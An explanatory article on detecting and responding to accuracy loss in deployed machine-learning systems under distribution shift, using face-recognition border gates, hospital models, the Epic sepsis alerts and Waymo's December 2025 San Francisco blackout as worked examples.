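Suppose an operator has 10,000 labelled comparisons from a time when 2% of travellers wore masks. The software got 10 of the 200 masked comparisons wrong and 29 of the 9,800 unmasked ones. If 90% of travellers now wear masks, each masked comparison gets a weight of 45 and each unmasked one about 0.1, and the estimated error rate is 4.5%.

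Nearly all of that estimate comes from ten errors, and chance could easily have produced six or fifteen instead. By the usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw², the 10,000 weighted comparisons are equivalent to only about 247 equally weighted ones. If the old comparisons had included no masked faces, the weight would be undefined.

The example is also easier than most real cases, because only one thing changed and a mask detector can measure it. Nobody can calculate p(x) for a whole photograph. Garg and colleagues therefore based the weights in their comparison on the classifier's confidence alone, which may explain why reweighting did poorly on several of the shifts in the table.

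### Disagreement between models that fit the old data

A third approach trains two networks on the same data from different random starting points and estimates the error rate as the share of new cases on which they disagree. It needs no confidence scores, but it fails when both networks make the same mistake. For example, if both learned to rely on the mouth, they may misread a masked face in the same way. In one test by Garg and colleagues on product reviews, the disagreement estimate was off by 17.9 percentage points, while the other methods were off by at most 2.4.

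A more cautious version looks for a rival that disagrees as much as possible. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains a bound that Rosenfeld and Garg published in 2023. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. Apart from an allowance for sampling error,

error_now ≤ error_before + (disagreement on new inputs − disagreement on old inputs).

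If the deployed model was wrong on 1% of old cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of old cases and 12% of new ones, the bound is 12%.

The reasoning resembles that of Rejectron, the algorithm that declines inputs on which rival classifiers differ. If the critic were the true rule, the bound would be exact, because disagreeing with the true rule means being wrong. The bound therefore holds if disagreement with the best critic rises at least as much as disagreement with the true rule. It also depends on training finding a critic close to the best one, because a poor critic makes the bound too low.

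### D3M, an alarm based on disagreement

D3M, from Nguyen and colleagues, uses disagreement to raise an alarm without estimating the error rate itself. It also avoids training new models during deployment. It works in three steps:

1. **Train.** The last layer of the network learns a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single set. Drawing from that range produces many slightly different versions of the classifier.
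2. **Calibrate.** The software draws a batch of familiar inputs, without labels, and compares the main model's answers with those of 5,000 versions. It records the disagreement rate of the version that differs most. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how large that rate normally gets.
3. **Deploy.** The software does the same with a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded ones.

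Suppose that in 90% of batches of 50 familiar inputs, the most contrary version disagrees with the main model on at most eight inputs. If it disagrees on 12 in a new batch, D3M raises an alarm. D3M does not need the original training data after calibration, which matters to a hospital that may not be allowed to keep patients' records for this purpose.

The versions differ only in the last layer, so they mostly agree. To get more variety, Nguyen and colleagues have each version pick its answers at random according to its probabilities, which they flatten in some tests. Disagreement then rises when the model becomes less confident. This suggests that D3M, like confidence scores, may miss mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

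### What the proofs about D3M cover

The guarantees apply to an idealised version of the method that handles problems with two possible answers and can search all classifiers that fit the old data. They also assume that the correct answer for each input does not change. Under those conditions, the false alarm rate on harmless shifts is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. Detecting a harmful shift takes fewer new inputs when the rise in disagreement is larger.

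If the classifiers that fit the old data can disagree with the main model as much on old inputs as on new ones, the detection rate is at most roughly the false alarm rate, however large the batch. A more accurate main model makes this less likely, because fewer other classifiers then fit the old data.

The proofs also define a harmful shift by possible disagreement rather than actual errors. A real loss of accuracy always meets this definition if the true rule is among the classifiers considered, since the true rule is then one of the rivals. The paper also gives a condition under which disagreement implies real harm, but no shift can meet it. Disagreement would have to rise by at least twice the distance between the old and new distributions, plus a margin, and it can never rise by more than that distance. An alarm from the idealised method therefore shows only that the model may have become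 less accurate.

### How D3M performed on hospital data

On standard datasets where accuracy was known to have fallen, Nguyen and colleagues measured how often each method raised an alarm, with a permitted false alarm rate of 10%:

| Method and batch size | Heart disease records | New CIFAR-style photographs | Tissue from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M, 10 inputs | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| D3M, 50 inputs | 69% | 74% | 99% |
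| D3M, 200 inputs | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Detectron, 10 inputs | 24% | 37% | 97% |
| Detectron, 50 inputs | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Comparing classifier outputs, 50 inputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |

Detectron, an earlier method, needs the original training data because it trains new rivals for each batch. It did better than D3M at 50 inputs on two of the three datasets. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart disease records. The figures for D3M include only runs that kept the false alarm rate on familiar data below 10%. An operator can make the same check before deployment and recalibrate if the rate is too high.

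The hospital study used records from seven hospitals, covering more than 200,000 patients with about 900 measurements each, to predict death within 14 days. The researchers trained one model on patients admitted before the second half of 2017 and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed, even though the pandemic began during this period, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods.

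To create a harmful change, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and mixed in patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and all the methods it was compared with detected the change. D3M's advantage in these data was that it ignored harmless changes. The harmful change was too extreme to show whether D3M would catch a subtle one.

### Reproducing the change on old labelled data

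An operator who knows what has changed can make the same change to old cases whose answers are known, then count the system's errors. NIST did this when it drew masks on border photographs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a method for a running system, where both the people and the data-processing software may have changed.

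The main example is a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. If recorded listening drops to zero, customers may have lost interest, in which case more of them will cancel. But the model would receive the same zeros if the software had failed to link customers to their listening records, in which case they would be no more likely to cancel than before.

Reweighting assumes the first explanation, that customers really became less active. When that was true, its estimate of the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When the link had instead failed for half the customers, reweighting was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 for assuming no change. A method that assumed the link had failed did poorly when customers really had become less active.

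Leest and colleagues' method handles both together:

1. Use the system's own logs to find which measurements a fault has affected and how often, for example a failed link for 50% of customers.
2. Introduce the same fault, at the same rate, into old labelled cases.
3. Reweight those cases to match the current customers, using only measurements that the fault has not touched.
4. Run the model on the result and count its errors.

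At a gate, the operator would draw masks on 90% of the old labelled photographs and then reweight them by, for instance, travellers' ages.

The researchers added simulated faults to real datasets. These are the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points:

| Data and fault | Assume no change | Reweighting | Reproduce the fault only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets, missing values | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
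| Music subscriptions, missing values | 13.5 | 4.9 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Music subscriptions, out-of-date records | 12.6 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Loan defaults, missing values | 6.7 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Doing both was best in all four rows, though not on every measure. For loan defaults with missing values, for example, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score. The main tests assumed that somebody had correctly identified every fault. When the researchers introduced four faults at once, the estimates became less accurate with each fault left unidentified.

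In a twelve-week simulation with five faults, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The share of customers who cancelled had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons the researchers did not establish. The drop would have occurred even without the simulated faults, so the logs contained nothing to reproduce. Labels arrived after 37 days, so an operator would have learned of the drop more than a month later.

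*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) generates altered versions of old X-rays, for example to imitate a different scanner. Across many models and shifts, performance changes on generated chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.93 with those on real shifted ones, compared with 0.30 for the best traditional way of altering images. Differences between patient groups were harder to predict than differences between scanners. The high correlation is encouraging for an operator who wants to simulate dim light, but only if the generated pictures match the gate's lighting.

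### Changes that a classifier ignores

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common monitors respond to harm or only to change. A change is detectable if a monitor can find it, task-relevant if it affects the model's outputs, and harmful if it makes performance worse. The study used two public chest X-ray classifiers and 2,000 X-rays altered in 30 ways (ten kinds of change, such as blur and brightness, at three strengths each). One monitor compared 64 numbers summarising the classifier's internal features with their old distribution, and it raised an alarm in 97% of tests. Another did the same with the classifier's outputs for five conditions, and it raised an alarm in 52%.

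To find out what those alarms meant, the researchers constructed a change that could not do any harm. A classifier's last layer computes its outputs as z = Wh + b, where h is the list of features. If Wδ = 0, adding δ to the features leaves every output the same. For instance, if an output is the sum of two features, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 does not change it.

The feature monitor raised an alarm for all six changes of this kind, and the output monitor raised none. In the altered X-rays, typically about 87% of the change in the features, measured by squared size, lay in directions that had no effect on the five outputs. A feature monitor can therefore correctly detect a change without giving any evidence of harm.

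In a follow-up with two other networks, however, the researchers shifted the outputs directly by fixed amounts, and the output monitor did better. It raised an alarm every time for the two larger amounts, while the feature monitor missed every shift.

Badea and colleagues then tried to predict harm from each monitor's readings. They measured harm as the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. They fitted a simple formula on nine kinds of change with one classifier and tested it on the tenth kind with the other. The average shift in predicted probabilities predicted harm best, with an error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average harm. The feature monitors did no better than that guess.

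Measuring harm by the loss of AUROC changed the ranking of the monitors. The shift in probabilities was then 63% less accurate than guessing the average, and the best feature monitor was 43% more accurate than guessing the average. The operator has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a monitor. A hospital that shows doctors a probability may care most about the Brier score, while one that uses the model to decide whose X-ray to read first cares about AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients.

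The X-ray study also tested a simplified version of the method in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024). This method trains a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, then monitors how often the second model flags a case. The original version limits the total chance of a false alarm, however long it runs, under an assumption about the second model. The simplified version performed poorly, but its second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors. The results are therefore not a fair test of the method, though they do show that it needs a working error predictor.

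The two main classifiers were weak, with average AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the researchers' minimum of 0.75. The two networks in the follow-up exceeded 0.75 and gave the same result for the harmless changes. However, all the altered X-rays were artificial, and Badea and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep collecting delayed labels to measure actual performance.

### Auditing 100 cases

A small number of labels can settle questions that no amount of unlabelled data can. Suppose a system normally gets 0.3% of cases wrong and a sudden change raises this to 5%. A person checks 100 recent cases, chosen at random, and raises an alarm if at least two are wrong. The binomial formula gives the chance of an alarm:

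| Alarm at | Error rate still 0.3% | Error rate now 1.24% | Error rate now 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 error or more | 26% | 71% | 99% |
| 2 errors or more | 4% | 35% | 96% |
| 3 errors or more | 0.4% | 13% | 88% |

With the alarm set at two errors, the audit catches the large rise 96% of the time and gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. It usually misses the smaller rise to 1.24%. Checking 400 cases and raising an alarm at four errors would catch that rise nearly three quarters of the time and give a false alarm about 3% of the time. An operator who repeats the 100-case audit every day should expect a false alarm about once a month.

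The audit is better at raising an alarm than at measuring accuracy. Two errors in 100 labeled cases are compatible with any true error rate from about 0.2% to 7%, so an operator who needs a precise figure has to label more cases after the alarm.

This kind of audit is more useful for an X-ray classifier, whose mistakes may otherwise go unnoticed for months, than for detecting false rejections at face recognition gates. Staff check rejected travellers anyway, and CUSUM can use those cases at once. The sample has to be random, because checking only the cases that look odd can exaggerate the harm.

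An operator can check a larger share of the doubtful cases if the estimate weights each group by its share of all cases. Suppose 20% of cases have low confidence. The operator checks 50 of these and finds ten errors, then checks 50 of the others and finds one. The overall error rate is about 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. Dividing the 11 errors by the 100 checked cases would overstate it as 11%.

The audited cases can also show where the model is still reliable. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* uses a limited number of new labels to train a second model that predicts whether the original model is right. If accuracy falls steadily as a site gets darker, the second model may only need to learn how errors vary with brightness, which takes far fewer labels than retraining the classifier.

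### Labels that arrive late or only for some cases

When labels arrive late, the first ones can be misleading. Three days after admission, a hospital using the model that predicts death within 14 days knows the outcome only for patients who have died, because nobody has yet survived 14 days. Accuracy calculated at that point would cover only deaths. The hospital should wait until 14 days after a given day's admissions before including any of those patients. Leest and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by leaving the most recent loans out of their tests, since the only ones with known outcomes had ended early.

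In breast cancer screening, as at a boarding gate, which labels arrive, and when, depends on the model's output. Further tests soon reveal false alarms, but missed cancers are found only when symptoms appear or at the next screening. An audit therefore has to include some cases that the model classified as normal.

Operators can also use late labels to test methods that estimate accuracy without labels. They can store each day's ATC estimate and compare it with the true error rate when the labels arrive. If the estimates were close through a winter and a camera upgrade, that is some evidence that they will be close after similar changes. If nobody wore a mask during that time, the comparison gives no evidence about how close the estimates will be when people start wearing them.

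### Measuring false matches at a working checkpoint

An operator learns almost nothing about false matches from auditing 100 travellers. If one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor and the software accepts one impostor in 1,000, an auditor would have to check about a million travellers to find one false match. But the operator can estimate the false match rate while the gates are running by comparing travellers with other people's reference images, as in a test beforehand.

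Suppose the checkpoint with 2,400 travellers an hour compares each new photograph with the reference images of 1,000 other people. That makes 2.4 million comparisons an hour, or fewer than 700 a second. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100,000, they should produce about 24 false matches an hour. If the FMR rises to one in 10,000, they should produce about 240. Ten minutes would be enough to see the difference, with about four false matches expected at the lower rate and 40 at the higher.

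Because the test reuses each photograph 1,000 times, one blurred picture that resembles many people could produce dozens of matches. The operator should also count how many different travellers match at least one stranger. If matches were spread evenly, about 24 travellers an hour would match a stranger at the lower FMR and about 228 at the higher one.

The reference images have to be the kind the gate uses. If travellers wear masks in their check-in pictures, a test against bare-faced passport photographs would miss the rise in false matches between masked faces. The operator also has to remove pairs that show the same person twice, such as a traveller with two bookings, because those matches would be correct.

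Privacy may limit this test more than computing power. The test compares travellers' faces with those of strangers for a reason unrelated to their journeys, and it may require the operator to keep images or templates longer than boarding requires. Its legality depends on the country and on what travellers have agreed to. The operator could instead compare travellers with a fixed set of reference images from 1,000 volunteers, photographed with and without masks. The software can then add each result to a running count and delete the traveller's template, so nobody learns who resembled whom.

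Testing on random pairs also understates the risk from look-alikes. Most random pairs differ in sex, age or ancestry and are easy to tell apart, but someone who borrows a passport will choose one whose owner looks similar. Suppose 5% of random pairs match on all three characteristics and produce nearly all the false matches. The FMR among those pairs is then about 20 times the average, so a measured rate of one in 100,000 means about one in 5,000 for an impostor who matches the owner on all three. An operator can measure this rate by counting similar pairs separately, if the records include sex, age and ancestry. The result will still be too low for siblings, or for an impostor who has picked the closest match from a large collection of stolen passports.

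## Deciding what happens after the alarm

An operator who knows that accuracy has dropped still has to decide what to do with the next traveller. Responses range from showing a warning to switching the model off. Milder responses keep more of the service running, but operators usually plan them for occasional doubtful cases, and they can fail when nearly every case is doubtful.

### Responses from a warning to a shutdown

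The mildest response is to tell the user that the model may be wrong. A radiologist who learns that the X-ray equipment's software changed overnight can read the next images without relying on the AI. A warning is enough when the user has time to check and another way to find the right answer. Warnings fail if they come too late, as in the Tesla crashes, or so often that people stop reading them.

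Operators can use the gate's screen to ask rejected travellers for a better photograph, for example with the mask below the nose. If lowering the mask let two thirds of them through (an invented figure), manual checks would fall from 120 an hour to 40. But a second attempt fails if the cause stays the same, and it takes time. At ten seconds per photograph, handling 40 travellers a minute takes about seven gates, or ten if 40% of them need a second photograph.

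The next option is to use a different sensor or credential. Masks don't affect fingerprints, but a fingerprint check works only for travellers whose fingerprints are already on file. The second check also has to stop impostors whom the first might miss. Scanning the passport again doesn't help, because someone who has borrowed a passport can scan it twice.

A person can deal with situations that nobody programmed for, but people also make mistakes. When a driverless taxi requests help, a remote assistant can advise it but does not steer it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a car run by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company. The car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Waymo had told the senator's office that its cars can reject assistants'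 advice.

An operator can also restrict the service to conditions where the model still works, for instance by closing the automatic gates in one badly lit terminal. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. The company said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the US, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). A restriction works only if the operator knows which conditions are affected. If the cause is a faulty camera update at every terminal, closing one terminal's gates leaves the fault in place at the others.

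Switching the model off stops its errors, but all its work must then be done another way. With the gates off, 2,400 travellers an hour need manual checks, which takes 80 officers doing 30 checks an hour each. If the gates stayed on and rejected 40% of travellers, only 32 officers would be needed, so a high rejection rate alone is a weak reason to close them. A large rise in false matches is a much stronger reason, because the operator can no longer trust the gates when they accept someone.

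Stopping a car can itself be dangerous. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith has long argued that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raises the concern that a car may pause in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not.

### When everyone needs the fallback at once

One officer is plenty for a checkpoint that rejects 0.3% of travellers, but a change that affects everybody can require dozens:

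| Travellers rejected | Manual checks an hour | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 7 | 1 |
| 5% | 120 | 4 |
| 40% | 960 | 32 |
| Gates switched off | 2,400 | 80 |

Four officers can barely manage 120 checks an hour, and only if travellers arrive evenly. Real arrivals come in bunches, so a fifth officer would be sensible.

If λ travellers an hour need a check and c officers each complete μ checks an hour, a queue that starts empty will contain about

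(λ − cμ) · t

people after t hours, as long as λ is larger than cμ. With four officers and 960 rejections an hour, it grows by 840 people an hour. After one hour, the officers would need another seven to clear it, even if nobody else joined.

The operator can shorten the queue by adding officers, speeding up the checks or admitting fewer travellers to the checkpoint. Only the last can take effect within minutes, so it helps to set a limit on the queue in advance. With four officers, 30 people waiting means a delay of about 15 minutes. A supervisor can slow admissions at that point without knowing why the gates are failing.

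### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The utility says the main outage began at 1:09 pm, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). It peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

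At first they worked in this one too. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this sequence:

- **From noon:** The company detected some dark signals, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- **About 3 pm:** Waymo began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 pm:** Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at intersections and added to the congestion.
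- **About 5:55 pm:** Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.
- **The next day:** Service resumed, except in areas that still had no power.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of the cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of those stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and the rest ended when someone retrieved it. Some news reports counted stops as cars when they described 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops.

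The small share of cars that needed retrieval still caused serious trouble. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a 2 March hearing (SFCTA, 2026) reports at least 63 manual retrievals. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

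The city relied on Waymo's telephone line for first responders to get the cars moved, but that line was overloaded too. City staff called it 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to remove the cars.

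### Why the requests piled up

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars in early 2026, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Suppose the numbers were similar in December. If the cars made all 7,000 crossings between noon and 6 pm, they averaged about 20 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a check, each assistant would have received one about every three and a half minutes, on top of requests from other cities.

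That average sounds manageable, so a sharp peak or poor handling of the queue probably contributed. Smith speculated soon after the blackout that the company lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who answered requests in order of arrival might have cleared a car to go while another was still blocking it.

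*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that other experts suspected the cars had lost their phone connection to the assistants. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests. Outsiders cannot easily check either explanation, because all seven companies that Markey's office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often people help their cars.

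Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. At the March hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company had not stopped at once because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. That aim is reasonable for one stranded car, but in a blackout every car that stays on the road may add to the queue.

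### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

Waymo made two technical changes that operators of other systems could copy. An internal alert now goes off whenever requests about dark signals rise suddenly. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, said in Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

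The regional marking removes the overload by removing human checks. This is a good trade if the assistants nearly always told the cars to go, but not if they often caught mistakes, so an operator considering a similar change should look up how often the human check altered the decision.

Waymo also told the hearing that it had introduced a triage system and trained its hotline staff further. Supervisors were not satisfied, partly because the company would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company had withheld the number of stops as a trade secret in January. It disclosed the number three weeks later. Since July 2026, a state law has required robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

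On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars got stuck again, in the crowds and traffic at San Francisco's fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 cars jammed the event's only parking area for hours, and that others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. A fix for dark signals could not have prevented this, because the traffic lights were not the problem.

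### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Hospitals had met the same problem in 2020. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts before and after the first COVID-19 case. These are some of their weekly figures, given as daily averages for all 24 hospitals:

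| Week begins | Patients | Alerts | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the week beginning 21 days before the first case to the week beginning 21 days after it, the number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. In the second week of the pandemic, the number of alerts fell slightly, but the share of patients with an alert was already rising. Monitoring the share could have revealed the change about a week earlier than monitoring the count.

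Nurses were the first to notice the problem at the University of Michigan, and their complaints led the hospital to switch the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's committee for clinical AI, said in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had found the level of alerts "untenable".

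Singh co-wrote two papers that explain the alerts somewhat differently. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be a change in p(y|x), not covariate shift. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but they did not measure the model's accuracy.

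The cancellations cannot explain the whole rise. If none of the patients who disappeared had ever set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. The actual share was 21%, so about 410 additional alerts a day came from new or sicker patients, false alarms, or both.

Either way, the hospital had reason to act, since even correct alerts are of little use if nobody has time to respond. But the study doesn't show whether the pause was good for patients, because it didn't count the sepsis cases that staff caught late without the alerts. To find out, a hospital in the same position could keep calculating the scores without displaying them and compare them with later diagnoses.

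### Why a lower threshold can admit impostors

At a gate, the quickest way to shorten the queue is to lower the decision threshold T, so that more masked travellers match. Suppose genuine and impostor scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the false match rate (FMR) at T is one in 100,000, and masks lower only the genuine scores. If masks raise the false non-match rate (FNMR) from 0.3% to 5%, the operator has to lower T by 1.1 standard deviations to bring the FNMR back to 0.3%. This raises the FMR to about one in 1,300.

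Everyone at the checkpoint will notice that loosening the match threshold cuts manual checks from 120 an hour to seven, but hardly anyone will notice the extra impostors. At a gate that compares each traveller with 200 stored photographs, a stranger's chance of matching at least one rises from 0.2% to about 14%. If both photographs show masks, the false match rate may be far above its target even before anyone changes the threshold.

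Keeping the old threshold and adding a lower one is safer. Travellers who score above the old threshold go through, those below the lower one see an officer, and those in between give a fingerprint. In the same example, about 113 travellers an hour would use the fingerprint reader and seven would see an officer. If the reader stops 99% of the impostors who reach it, the overall FMR is about one in 56,000, which is nearly twice the original rate but far lower than one in 1,300.

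### Recalibrating and returning to service

Before changing the model, the operator should find out what went wrong. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when a hospital changed its record-keeping software. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Adjusting the input data let the model work with both systems.

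If the cause is a lasting change in the travellers themselves, recalibration takes these steps:

1. Collect labelled photographs from the new conditions, with a variety of real masks and skin tones, and set some aside for testing.
2. Set T from impostor comparisons in those conditions, as NIST did for bare faces. Use separate thresholds for bare faces, one masked face and two masked faces, so that the gates still work when people take their masks off.
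3. Measure the FNMR at the new thresholds on the photographs set aside, and work out how many officers it would require.
4. If that is more than the checkpoint can supply, retrain or replace the software. Do not lower T to fit the staffing.

The order matters because a manager with a long queue will be tempted to start from the number of officers available and accept whatever FMR that produces.

The new version should then run silently, giving its answers while staff make every decision without seeing them. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this when a hospital introduces a model in a new setting. Twelve officers could check everyone at a single gate that handles 360 travellers an hour. In ten hours they would measure a rejection rate of 1.5% to within about 0.4 percentage points. Measuring the FMR still requires comparisons with strangers' photographs.

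Good results at one gate may not hold at another. The supplement cites software for diagnosing cataracts that was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial at several hospitals. An airport should therefore reopen its gates in stages and check the results at each terminal.

The conditions for reopening the gates should be stricter than those for closing them. If the gates close at 120 manual checks an hour and reopen at 119, they may open and close all day. Requiring a full day below 60 checks an hour before reopening avoids this. The alarm also needs a new baseline after recalibration. If the recalibrated gates normally reject 1.5% of travellers, the more sensitive CUSUM detector, which is set for 0.3%, will go off again in about half an hour.

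### Legal duties to monitor and suspend

The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use a high-risk AI system to monitor it according to its instructions. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, if they have reason to think it may present a risk, as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by Annex I, including AI in medical devices. Annex III covers some biometric systems but not those that only confirm a claimed identity, so a gate that compares each traveller with one passport photograph may be exempt.

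US medical-device rules concentrate on reporting harm. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to. Hospitals have no general duty to suspend a model because its accuracy has fallen. If the FDA has approved a manufacturer's plan for future changes, the manufacturer can recalibrate or retrain the model within that plan without a new application.

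### Rehearsing a sudden change

Several critics of Waymo's response called for rehearsals. Koopman suggested mock disaster drills with city officials present. In a paper co-written two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley had urged regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. After the fireworks, Lurie asked the state to require companies to demonstrate their readiness "through testing and exercises", EVwire reports.

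At the checkpoint, a rehearsal could replay a recorded busy morning through a copy of the gate software. From a moment that the staff don't know in advance, 90% of the faces have masks drawn on them. The alarm goes to the supervisor who would really receive it, and volunteers play the rejected travellers so that officers have to carry out real checks. Other runs can use different conditions:

- masks on only a fifth of travellers
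- masks in both photographs
- half the lamps switched off
- a network failure that also cuts off the backup system
- a harmless change, such as winter coats, to see whether anyone closes the gates needlessly

The officers and supervisor on duty should take part in the rehearsals, along with the airlines, the software vendor, the border agency and the emergency services. Whoever has the authority to close the gates should also take part, because a supervisor who has to wait for permission may lose the time that a fast alarm saved. At least one rehearsal should take place at a weekend, when senior staff may be hard to reach.

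The operator should write down what counts as a pass before the rehearsal starts. Reasonable limits for this checkpoint might be:

| What to measure | Pass |
|---|---|
| Alarm when 90% wear masks | Within 10 minutes |
| Alarm when a fifth wear masks | Within 90 minutes |
| Decision after the alarm | Within 5 minutes |
| Longest wait for an officer | 15 minutes |
| False match rate during the replay | No higher than one in 100,000 |
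| Emergency services' calls | Answered within 30 seconds |
| Harmless change | Gates stay open |

The five-minute limit is strict because the queue for manual checks would grow quickly. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests surged. If the checkpoint took that long to respond while its gates rejected 40% of travellers, about 880 people would need manual checks. Four officers would have checked 110 of them, and 770 would still be waiting.

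If the staff fail the rehearsal, the operator should fix the problem and run another with a different change, because people who have practised only with masks may not know what to do when the lights fail.
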